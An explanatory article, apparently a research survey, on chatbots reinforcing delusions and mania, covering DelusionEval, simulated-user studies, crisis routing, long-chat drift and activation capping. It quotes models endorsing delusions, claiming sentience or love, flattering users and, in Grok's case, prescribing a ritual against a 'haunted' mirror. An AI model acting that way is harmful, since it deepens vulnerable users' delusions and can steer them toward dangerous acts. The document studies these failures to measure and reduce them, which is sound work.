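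OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) describes a broader test. It contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies and 53.5% are not acute, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Two specialists independently wrote grading criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance. The grader is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which could share blind spots with the OpenAI models it scores. OpenAI found that models had improved but still struggled to ask for the right context and to judge how urgent a situation was. Both skills matter with mania, which a chatbot may be able to recognise only by asking how much the user has slept.

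Reality testing, or checking beliefs against the facts, is only one of eight qualities that MentalHealthBench measures, so a model could raise its total score through better advice or more empathy and still reinforce delusions as often as before. The total score on HealthBench, an older OpenAI test of general medical conversations, was even less informative about delusions. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in that test, of which only 0.9%, about three, concerned psychosis. A separate score for reinforcing delusions would be more useful than either total. Outside researchers have begun to measure this behaviour more directly. For example, Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, simulated users with psychosis and mania in conversation with 77 versions of AI systems.

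## How much delusion reinforcement remained in the models of 2026?

By mid-2026 the most resistant chatbots almost never endorsed a delusion, while others still did so in more than half of their replies on DelusionEval, a test built from real conversations. The test also covers two years of OpenAI's models, whose delusional behaviour rose and then fell steeply. We can learn more about the cause from that rise and fall than from the latest scores alone.

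### Replaying real conversations

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from the chat logs of people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, the same collection the Stanford-led study used. They cut the logs into windows of up to 20 messages, then used automatic filters and manual review to find windows in which the chatbot had clearly shown a particular behaviour. This gave them 589 conversation histories from 18 users.

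The tested model first receives the user's opening message in a window and writes a reply. It then receives that message again, followed by the original chatbot's reply and the user's next message, and writes another reply. The model's own replies are left out of the conversation, so every model gets the same one. But this means a sensible first reply can't calm the user down. The model also has to continue from the old chatbot's mistakes as if they were its own, so DelusionEval mostly measures whether a model can break out of a delusional conversation, rather than whether it would have started one.

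The researchers score 16 behaviours in five groups. The delusional group has four: endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, overstating what the chatbot can do, and bringing in metaphysical themes. The others cover sycophancy, the relationship with the user, facilitating harm and discouraging it. A judge model, GPT-5.1, rates from 0 to 10 how clearly a reply shows the behaviour for which the researchers chose that window. Each behaviour has a cutoff of 5, 7 or 9, and its rate is

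rate = (replies at or above the cutoff) / (all replies scored for that behaviour).

GPT-5.1, the judge, agreed with the human majority on 79.8% of messages that people had already labelled (Cohen's kappa 0.51). Its judgments are too unreliable to establish a difference of a few points between two models, but random errors are unlikely to produce a 30-point gap.

### How bad was the starting point?

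The chatbots in the original transcripts showed delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the scored replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. GPT-4o, which had written about 64% of the original replies, showed it in only 50.3% when the researchers reran it on the same histories. Measured from that rerun, the fall to GPT-5.4 is roughly half the 71 percentage points measured from the original transcripts.

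Moore and colleagues expected a gap between the transcripts and the rerun because they had deliberately chosen conversations that went badly. A second attempt at such conversations looks better even if nobody has fixed anything, as with OpenAI's tests built from past failures. Sycophancy also fell, from 62.2% in the transcripts to 35.5% in the rerun.

Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The rerun used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and some of the users had probably talked to the more sycophantic versions of spring 2025. The rerun also left out ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of other conversations. But it is still the fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 showed 34.7 points less delusional behaviour than GPT-4o did in the rerun (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6), a fall of more than two-thirds.

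### A rise, then a fall

Moore and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1, which came between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

| Model | Version tested | All delusional behaviour | Endorsing a delusion | All sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 32.3% | 18.5% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 50.3% | 36.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | about 49% | 32.1% | about 33% |
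| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 15.6% | 1.2% | about 21% |

The increase from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o was 18 points (95% confidence interval 15 to 22), and it remained when the researchers left out any one of the users. Something about GPT-4o therefore seems to have made the behaviour worse. The April 2025 ratings reward can't have been the cause, because this version of GPT-4o was already five months old by then.

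An earlier reward for pleasing people is an obvious possible cause. OpenAI may also have used different example replies or different pretraining text, or GPT-4o may have been better at picking up the pattern of a conversation and continuing it.

The test probably exaggerates the increase. Most of the histories contain GPT-4o's own replies, chosen because they were bad, so they concentrate on its weak points, and GPT-4o may be especially likely to continue in the same style. GPT-4 Turbo didn't have this disadvantage. Conversations that had gone wrong with GPT-4 Turbo would provide a useful check, but the logs contain too few of them.

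GPT-4 Turbo behaved delusionally in 32.3% of its replies, so whatever was special about GPT-4o added to a substantial existing tendency. Some or all of that tendency could have come from post-training, since GPT-4 Turbo was a finished assistant rather than a base model.

The formula for ideal reward training gives a sense of the sizes involved. Assume for simplicity that all three models started from the same base model, that β = 1, and that every delusional reply gets the same advantage or penalty. Going from 32.3% to 50.3% multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by

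(0.503 / 0.497) / (0.323 / 0.677) ≈ 2.1,

which takes an extra reward of only about 0.75 points, the natural logarithm of 2.1. Going from 50.3% down to 15.6% takes a penalty of about 1.7 points. But if the base model had behaved this way in only one reply in 10,000, rewards would have had to favour delusional replies by about 8.5 points to reach GPT-4 Turbo's level. Small changes in reward could therefore explain the whole rise and fall, while the first 32.3% would need either a very strong reward or a base model that already had the habit.

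This pattern fits amplification best. If the behaviour had come from pretraining and later training had merely failed to suppress it, we would expect its rate to stay roughly the same until OpenAI began to penalise it, but the rate rose with GPT-4o. If reward had created the behaviour from almost nothing, GPT-4 Turbo's training must already have strongly rewarded delusional replies, even though that model's sycophancy score was no higher than GPT-5.4's. We can't rule out either explanation, because a change in pretraining could also have caused the increase. The fall is weaker evidence than the rise, since OpenAI had by then trained its models directly against both sycophancy and bad replies to psychosis.

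### What was left in GPT-5.4

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4 were about equally sycophantic, yet GPT-5.4 showed half as much delusional behaviour. This suggests that sycophancy and delusional behaviour can change independently, but the kind of sycophancy also changed greatly, which the totals don't show.

| Behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming the user | 64.3% | 88.6% | 61.7% |
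| Restating what the user said | 13.1% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Finding grand significance in the user or their ideas | 23.6% | 45.1% | 6.7% |
| Claiming to be sentient | 18.1% | 45.4% | 13.9% |
| Bringing in metaphysical themes | 65.0% | 80.6% | 41.1% |

Much of the sycophancy that remained was harmless. For example, when a user announced that they had been sober for 30 days, a smaller GPT-5.4 model congratulated them, and the judge scored the reply 10 out of 10 for affirmation. Telling users that their ideas are momentous is far more dangerous for someone with delusions of grandeur, and this behavior fell almost as steeply after GPT-4o as endorsing delusions did. The kind of sycophancy most relevant to delusions therefore fell along with delusion reinforcement, either because they share a cause or because OpenAI trained against both.

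The 15.6% is also a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.4 treated a delusion as true. Most of it comes from metaphysical themes, which can include an ordinary discussion of the soul. Outright endorsement had nearly disappeared, at 1.2%, but some other replies were still worrying. When a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things, GPT-5.4 replied, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset." The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied to the same message that it has no feelings in the human sense.

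GPT-5.4 also did more to protect users. It discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of the relevant replies and violence in 51.0%, compared with 30.0% and 7.2% for GPT-4o. These are large improvements, but nearly half of the replies that should have discouraged violence still didn't.

### One delusional history, five models

Nicholls and colleagues used people instead of a language model to grade the replies. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who becomes convinced that the world is a computer simulation. The conversation ran for 116 turns in ChatGPT, and by the end the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and started a shared log of evidence for the simulation.

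The instant version of GPT-5 wrote Anima's replies in September 2025, so it had been through OpenAI's training against sycophancy but not yet the October update on mania and psychosis. Because the researcher was steering the conversation towards delusion, the exchange doesn't show how often such a collapse would happen, but it does show that one was still possible despite the sycophancy penalty.

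The team then gave this history to five models, each of which read Anima's replies as its own. There were three conditions: no history, the first 50 turns, or all 116. In each, the model answered 12 test messages about subjects such as stopping medication or cutting off family, and the full history came with four more. Three coders with psychology training, who didn't know which model had written a reply, rated ten behaviours from 0 to 3. The risk score averages four of them:

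risk = (accepting the delusion + adding to it + advice to act on it + misleading claims about AI) / 4.

The safety score averages challenging the delusion, concern for the user, referral to help and de-escalation.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

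Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two groups, even though the team collected only one reply to each message in each condition. When the coders rated the same replies, their scores agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). However, a single coder rated most of the replies, and the study used only one fictional user.

The same conversation history raised the risk scores of GPT-4o and Gemini but lowered GPT-5.2's. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after the first 50 turns, while its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. It apologised for "its" earlier replies and quoted Lee's own words back to him as a warning sign. A habit of continuing the conversation in the same style may come from pretraining, but later training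 can evidently make a model respond to the same history by intervening. That ability has limits, since the newer GPT-5.4 got somewhat worse as DelusionEval's histories grew longer.

Flattery was again a poor predictor of danger, since the coders' separate scores for praise didn't rise and fall consistently with those for the risk behaviours. GPT-4o averaged only 1.00 for praise but 2.13 for accepting Lee's delusion. Gemini often gave Lee protective advice without questioning his beliefs. It urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers, for example, but only so that he could go on cataloguing glitches in the simulation. When the researchers later revealed that this was a test, Gemini correctly explained that it had reinforced the delusions of someone in crisis, so it had the relevant knowledge but hadn't applied it.

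### Reading a delusion as a story

Grok's mistakes provide some of the best evidence for the pretraining-based explanation. When a user with no conversation history said their reflection was behaving strangely, Grok confirmed a haunting and told them to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting Psalm 91 backwards. Nicholls and colleagues think it was responding to the genre of the message. It continued horror with more horror and science fiction with more science fiction.

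The researchers tested this informally by changing the details. When a user with no history declared their love, Grok replied that it had no emotions. After the researchers added the name Anima and some shared discoveries, Grok declared its love in return. The user wanted the same thing both times, so if Grok had simply learned to give people what they want, it should have returned the user's love both times. A model that continues stories would be more likely to do so once there was a story to continue. But the extra details may also have made the user seem more invested, so a model trained to please could have reacted to them too.

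Moore and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3.5, an open model whose written reasoning they could read. It often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it gave an answer, but this reasoning is about what fits the story and doesn't mention flattery or approval.

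Developers could have encouraged this habit after pretraining. Creative writing is a popular use of chatbots, and people presumably give good ratings to a model that stays in character. Rewarding good fiction could have taught Qwen or Grok to play along, even if nobody rewarded them for agreeing with a delusion.

### New conversations with simulated users

DelusionEval and the Lee experiment both start from conversations in which another chatbot has already responded badly. Transluce instead tested each model in conversations it had conducted from the beginning. Its 157 simulated users, who showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, took part in more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI systems released between May 2024 and July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and check the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for.

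The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. The figures for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 were 69% to 82%. DelusionEval's percentages count single replies, so they are not comparable with these. A chatbot that fails in one of every 20 replies would have a low score on DelusionEval but could still fail in a large share of long conversations.

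OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among the last models released in this period, became generally available on 9 July, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Digital Trends, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Transluce found it less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. The article gives no figure, so Sol's improvement over GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.2 is unclear.

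Most outside researchers test models through the API, while most people use an app. Transluce could compare the two because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access. The apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that point users to crisis services. This makes API results for recent models more trustworthy. But Transluce could test the older models only through the API, and an earlier comparison had found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. The figures of 69% to 82% may therefore exaggerate how badly the chatbots people used behaved, and how much they have improved since.

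Those older scores show similarly high failure rates for three companies' models, so a mistake peculiar to OpenAI can't be the main explanation. The cause is probably something the companies had in common. But they all pretrained on human text and trained on human preferences, so the scores can't separate the effects of the two.

Newer models also fail differently, increasingly mixing helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A chatbot may urge a user to seek support and then still supply the story that encourages the delusion, whereas older systems were more likely to supply the story alone. We might expect this if developers had added expressions of concern without removing the models' tendency to go along with the user's request. Because of these mixed replies, a test that mainly checks for a referral to help will overestimate how much delusion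 reinforcement has fallen.

### Do corrections last?

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that some newer models still affirm delusions that they can identify. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash with simulated users. A model correctly criticised a delusional claim when shown it on its own, but affirmed the same claim in conversation.

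Luthra then tried to interrupt the pattern by telling the model to be honest, asking it to assess its own behaviour, and pointing out that its replies had made the user more confident. Each attempt got models to disagree openly, but they drifted back to affirming the delusion within a few turns. Removing the emotional content from the user's messages made no clear difference. Luthra suspects the models were following their own earlier replies, as Mehta and colleagues' analysis of real logs would suggest, but did not test this directly. Most attempts involved only one model and few conversations.

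Simulated users are a weakness of all these experiments except DelusionEval, because a language model playing a patient may be too cooperative or too obvious. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated patients more realistic by training a simulator on 516 psychotherapy cases, each represented as a network of causal links, such as fear making it hard to concentrate. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the resulting patients and rated them more authentic than those of rival simulators. The team still found safety failures in long conversations between AI systems and simulated vulnerable users, so the failures in other studies are probably not just caused by unrealistic role-play.

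### What differences between developers show

DelusionEval found very large differences between companies' models, all of them available in the first half of 2026.

| Model | Developer | Endorsing a delusion | Claiming to be sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 32.1% | 50.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 62.3% | 66.2% |

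Model size explains little of the difference between models. Across the three GPT-5.4 models, the rate of all delusional behaviour ranged only from 11.2% to 18.0%, and the middle-sized model had the lowest. The smallest Qwen model endorsed fewer delusions than a much larger one, but it isn't necessarily safer, since it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the relevant replies. More reasoning before replying didn't clearly help GPT-5.4 either.

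Developers' choices evidently matter a great deal, and those choices include the pretraining text. Grok could have scored high because xAI rewarded it for playing along, trained it less against delusions, or pretrained it on text with more conspiracy theories and fan fiction. GPT-5.4's low score doesn't establish that it started with a weaker tendency to reinforce delusions than Grok, because OpenAI had already trained its models to respond better to them.

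## What do crisis routing and long-chat measures show?

Several safeguards that developers added in 2025 and 2026 pass a message to another model, show a helpline number or suggest a break, without changing the model that reinforces delusions. These measures may protect users, but we can learn almost nothing from them about what caused the behaviour. Experiments on long conversations are more useful, because they show which kinds of bad behaviour increase as a chat gets longer.

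### Break reminders, helplines and routing

OpenAI added break reminders first. On 4 August 2025, ChatGPT began interrupting long sessions with a pop-up that asked whether it was a good time for a break and offered the buttons "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful" (OpenAI, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last to trigger the reminder, and it has not published how many people stopped. A break could do some good if the user then starts a new chat instead of continuing in the same context, since Gemini rejected Allan Brooks's theory when he asked about it in a new chat.

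OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to refer users who express suicidal intent to a crisis line: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an online directory elsewhere. Anthropic also uses a classifier, a small separate model that scans conversations on Claude.ai. When it detects suicidal thoughts, or fiction about suicide, Claude.ai shows a banner with links to local services. Neither company has published a measured effect for these referrals. Such a measurement would be poor evidence about delusions anyway, because a chatbot can give a helpline number and accept a delusion in the same reply.

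On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon route some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

By the end of the month OpenAI was testing a broader version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might react to any sensitive or emotional topic, and that it switched models temporarily, one message at a time. The Decoder reports that users identified one of the stricter models as "gpt-5-chat-safety". In early October OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to the newly updated GPT-5 Instant so that users would get help faster, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive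 Interactions* (2025).

OpenAI later listed routing, helplines and break reminders among its improvements, but did not report a separate effect for any of them. Outsiders would have struggled to measure the effect of routing because OpenAI changed both its trigger and its destination within about five weeks.

A trigger based on distress can also miss delusions that make people feel wonderful. A man who believes he has rewritten physics may be delighted for weeks and show distress only when the belief collapses. Models can learn to step in earlier. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulated conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested help to 67% of deluded users as soon as they became mildly distressed, and to nearly all of them by the eighth turn.

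### Why another model's reply reveals so little

Suppose a router catches a share *d* of the messages in which a user expresses a delusion, and sends them from GPT-4o to a safer model. If the two models endorse delusions at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, users will see a rate of

(1 − *d*)*r*₁ + *d* *r*₂.

On DelusionEval, GPT-4o endorsed delusions in 36.7% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. A router that sent half of GPT-4o's messages to GPT-5.4 would reduce the overall rate to about 19%. GPT-4o would still endorse delusions in 36.7% of its own replies, regardless of what had taught it to do so.

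OpenAI could have learned more about the cause by comparing GPT-4o's replies before and after a routed message. The switch was temporary, so GPT-4o would often have resumed the chat with the safer model's reply in its context, and would have processed that reply as its own. If a chatbot mainly follows its own earlier replies, as Mehta and colleagues' analysis suggests, GPT-4o should have reinforced the delusion less for a while. If it mainly gives users what they want, it should have gone back to agreeing as soon as the user repeated the belief. OpenAI published no such comparison before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

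### Safety summaries

A person may mention a plan to hurt someone in one chat and ask an innocent-sounding question in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a measure for such cases called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to this context, for example by calming the situation or refusing to give dangerous details.

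The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions. When OpenAI discussed extending the method, it mentioned biology and cybersecurity.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement in safe responses | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The summaries should matter mainly in the tests that span several conversations, since a model can already read the earlier part of a single chat. So the gains within one conversation probably come from the new training. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the size of the gains is unclear. If 50% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

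OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

A summary could easily make things worse for someone with delusions. When Aquilina and colleagues had four open models summarise the conversation before each reply, the odds that a model suggested help fell by 39%. The models also confirmed delusions somewhat more often, although that increase could be due to chance. The researchers think a model that summarises a delusional conversation repeats the delusion just before it answers. OpenAI's notes are much narrower, and a separate model writes them, so they may avoid this problem. Nobody has published a test of such notes in delusional conversations.

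### The reminder in long Claude chats

Anthropic appears to have repeated some of its instructions to Claude during long conversations. Outsiders know about this mainly from users who posted text labelled as a long-conversation reminder. The text instructs Claude not to open with praise, to assess users' theories critically, and to break character if a role-play seems to be confusing someone about what Claude is. It also covers users who may be experiencing mania or psychosis.

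These copies are unverified, but they are probably genuine, because their passage on mania and psychosis closely resembles the one in Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic publishes only one version of its core system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Willison describes other instructions in Claude's context that are missing from the published prompt. Anthropic's December 2025 post on users' well-being covers the crisis banner and the company's tests, but not the reminder. No official account seems to explain how long a conversation had to be before the reminder appeared, and Anthropic has not published any measurement of the reminder's effect.

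The reminder may do little about delusions, judging by similar prompts. Aquilina and colleagues' fixed safety prompt did not clearly reduce how much models confirmed delusions, and the effect of Luthra's instruction to be honest wore off within a few turns. The effect of a single reminder might fade in the same way. Repeating it could help, but might irritate users whose chats are long for harmless reasons, such as an evening's work on a novel.

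### What happens as a chat grows

In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly give a helpline number when a user first mentioned suicide, but give a response that violated OpenAI's safeguards many messages later. OpenAI did not include a failure rate in the statement.

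Two months later the company reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". The new test used realistic scenarios in which the model was especially likely to fail. These conversations contained requests for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so the figure measures how reliably the October model kept refusing them. A model could refuse all of them and still agree with a user's delusion that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts.

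Anthropic's results show that single-message tests can poorly predict how models will do in longer conversations, and can miss most of the difference between two models. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and the newer Opus 4.5 to 98.6%. In conversations of several turns, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in only 56% of scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 86%. The longer tests also included more ambiguous situations and checked more aspects of each reply, so length alone doesn't account for the lower scores.

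Moore and colleagues isolated the effect of length more carefully. They took the conversation windows from DelusionEval and added up to 400 earlier messages from the same chat in front of them. GPT-5.4 then answered the same user message with the same recent history, and only the older part of the conversation differed. The researchers estimated the effect with a regression,

*y* = α + β₁(*N* / 100) + β₂(*p* / 0.1) + error,

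where *y* is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of added messages, and *p* is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies that had already shown it. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of 100 more messages when that share stays the same.

| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Effect of 100 more messages |
|---|---|
| Delusional behaviour | About 4 points more |
| Claims of affection or a special relationship | About 6 points more |
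| Discouraging self-harm or violence | About 4 points less |
| Sycophancy | No detectable change |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | No detectable change |

If the trend is roughly linear, 350 extra messages would add about 14 percentage points of delusional behaviour, nearly doubling GPT-5.4's usual 15.6%. The reported cases often involved far longer conversations.

Moore and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant replies with no added history and in 41.1% with 350 added messages. This is compatible with OpenAI's 95% figure, because failing to discourage self-harm is different from giving instructions for it. GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in DelusionEval's main test.

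The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% may partly reflect a change in the sample. Only windows with at least 350 earlier messages could contribute to the higher figure, and users who have talked for that long may be in a worse state. The researchers repeated the analysis on a constant set of windows for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but published no such check for self-harm. The self-harm results also come from only six users.

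Moore and colleagues conclude that a chat's length has an effect beyond that of the chatbot's earlier delusional replies piling up. The regression only partly supports this, because it controls for the share of replies that are delusional but not for how many there are. If half of the chatbot's replies are delusional, a history with 20 replies contains 10 delusional ones and a history with 200 contains 100. GPT-5.4 may have been responding to the larger number of delusional replies.

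### A direction inside the model

Researchers have also looked for this kind of drift inside models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant.

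They studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. Another model checked whether the replies really played the part. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and compared them with the activations when the model answered as itself:

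Assistant Axis = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations across the other roles).

The roles of evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie towards the assistant end of this axis, while bards, ghosts and sea monsters lie towards the other. When the researchers pushed a model's activations away from the assistant end, it became more likely to claim a human name and life story. Pushing harder often produced mystical, theatrical prose, similar to what many chatbots wrote in the reported cases of delusion.

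Lu and colleagues also tested when models drift without such pushing. They had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, especially when users revealed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to describe its own experience. Users often do both in chats that reinforce delusions.

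The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift did not simply build up with every turn, and in one case it reversed. Qwen had been playing a criminal broker and consistently answering harmful questions. It returned to the assistant's usual range after the user asked for a series of ordinary explanations, and then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport. A long chat may therefore be dangerous mostly because of what the user keeps bringing up. DelusionEval suggests that the older history also matters, since GPT-5.4's replies changed even though the recent messages were the same.

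### Stopping the drift

Lu and colleagues then limited how far a model could move from the assistant end, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the model's activations at some layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest position allowed, they replace *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis. Suppose that *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. A model at position 7 stays where it is, because min(2, 0) is zero. A model at position 3 moves back to 5. Everything about the activations that doesn't lie along the axis remains the same.

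The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which was close to the assistant's average. In Qwen, they applied the cap to layers 46 to 53 of 64. They tested it with 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers by giving the model a new persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

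The researchers also tested the cap on a delusional conversation. A simulated user told Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher and kept pushing when it gave cautious answers. Without the cap, Qwen began to agree as it drifted from the assistant end. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." It later called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap in place, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously, did not reinforce the delusion and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

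This striking result comes from only one conversation. Lu and colleagues chose the cap for its performance on the harmful prompts and then checked that it worked in their case studies, so we don't know how often it would fail in new conversations. The user's messages stayed the same whatever Qwen wrote, and a real user might have pushed harder against the more cautious replies. None of the three models was among the most advanced of its time, and the researchers had turned off Qwen's reasoning mode.

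Capping counteracts the behaviour, so its success doesn't show where the behaviour came from. An experiment with base models is more relevant to the cause. The researchers took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to push the activations of the corresponding base models as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". Pushing towards the assistant end produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, and fewer in which the speaker had a spiritual or religious purpose. So the contrast between a sensible adviser and a mystic seems to exist before post-training, which then moves the model towards the adviser. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to that role.

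### A pretrained habit, or too little training on long chats?

GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour increased with the length of the chat, but its sycophancy did not. This fits the pretraining-based explanation better than the explanation that the model learned to please users. But OpenAI had also trained its recent models against sycophancy, and that training may have stayed more effective in long chats than the training against delusional behaviour.

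OpenAI's admission suggests another explanation, that developers did most of their post-training on short conversations and it has less effect in long ones. This fits the decline in how often GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm and violence, which it presumably learned to do in post-training. Earlier research cited by Lu and colleagues found a possible mechanism. Models attend less to their system prompt as a conversation continues, and so drift from the character it describes. The same could happen with Anthropic's instructions, which would be a good reason to repeat them.

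These readings are compatible, because weak training on long chats can explain why a safeguard fails but not what the model does instead. Once the safeguard has weakened, the model might default to continuing the story, or to pleasing the user, which earlier training rewarded.

The Qwen conversation slightly favours the explanation that the model is continuing the story out of habit. Post-training produces the assistant persona, so if rewards had made that persona more likely to confirm delusions, holding Qwen closer to it should have made the conversation worse. Instead, the conversation improved. Supporters of the reward-based explanation can reply that rewards may have taught the model to leave the persona whenever a user seems to want a soulmate or a prophet. Lu and colleagues describe Qwen's uncapped replies as sycophantic.

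A more direct test would put the same earlier messages in the context of a base model and each later checkpoint of that model. If delusional replies already increased with chat length in the base model, the increase would have come from pretraining. If it appeared only after preference training, rewards would be the more likely cause. Moore and colleagues measured the effect of length only in GPT-5.4, a finished model.

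## At which stage of training does sycophancy appear?

In most of the open models researchers have tested, sycophancy appears before preference training begins, and some is already present in the base model. Preference training can still make one kind of sycophancy more than twice as common. Some developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can put the same questions to all of them, which gives more direct evidence about the cause than any fix does. But these studies measure sycophancy, and nobody seems to have tested delusion reinforcement this way.

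### An early disagreement

The first studies disagreed, as Yao and colleagues recount. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large models agreed with a user's stated opinions even before RLHF. In their test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. Wei and colleagues found similar behavior in 2023 in Google's largest PaLM base models, and instruction tuning made it stronger. But the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the Anthropic tests on OpenAI's base models that year and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user.

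The results may conflict because the companies' models had different starting points. If Anthropic had adapted its models to behave like polite assistants before reinforcement learning, its "pretrained" result would reflect some post-training.

Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to human preference data. After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs. This became the standard explanation, but Yang and colleagues point out that later papers often repeated it without testing the earlier stages of training.

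### When does optimising a reward increase agreement?

Training on biased human preferences does not always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues showed that agreement rises only if agreeing replies have a larger average weight, e^(β*r*), than correcting ones. This weight depends on a reply's score and on how strongly training favors high scores (β). When β is small, agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average. When β is large, the few highest-scoring replies matter far more than the average.

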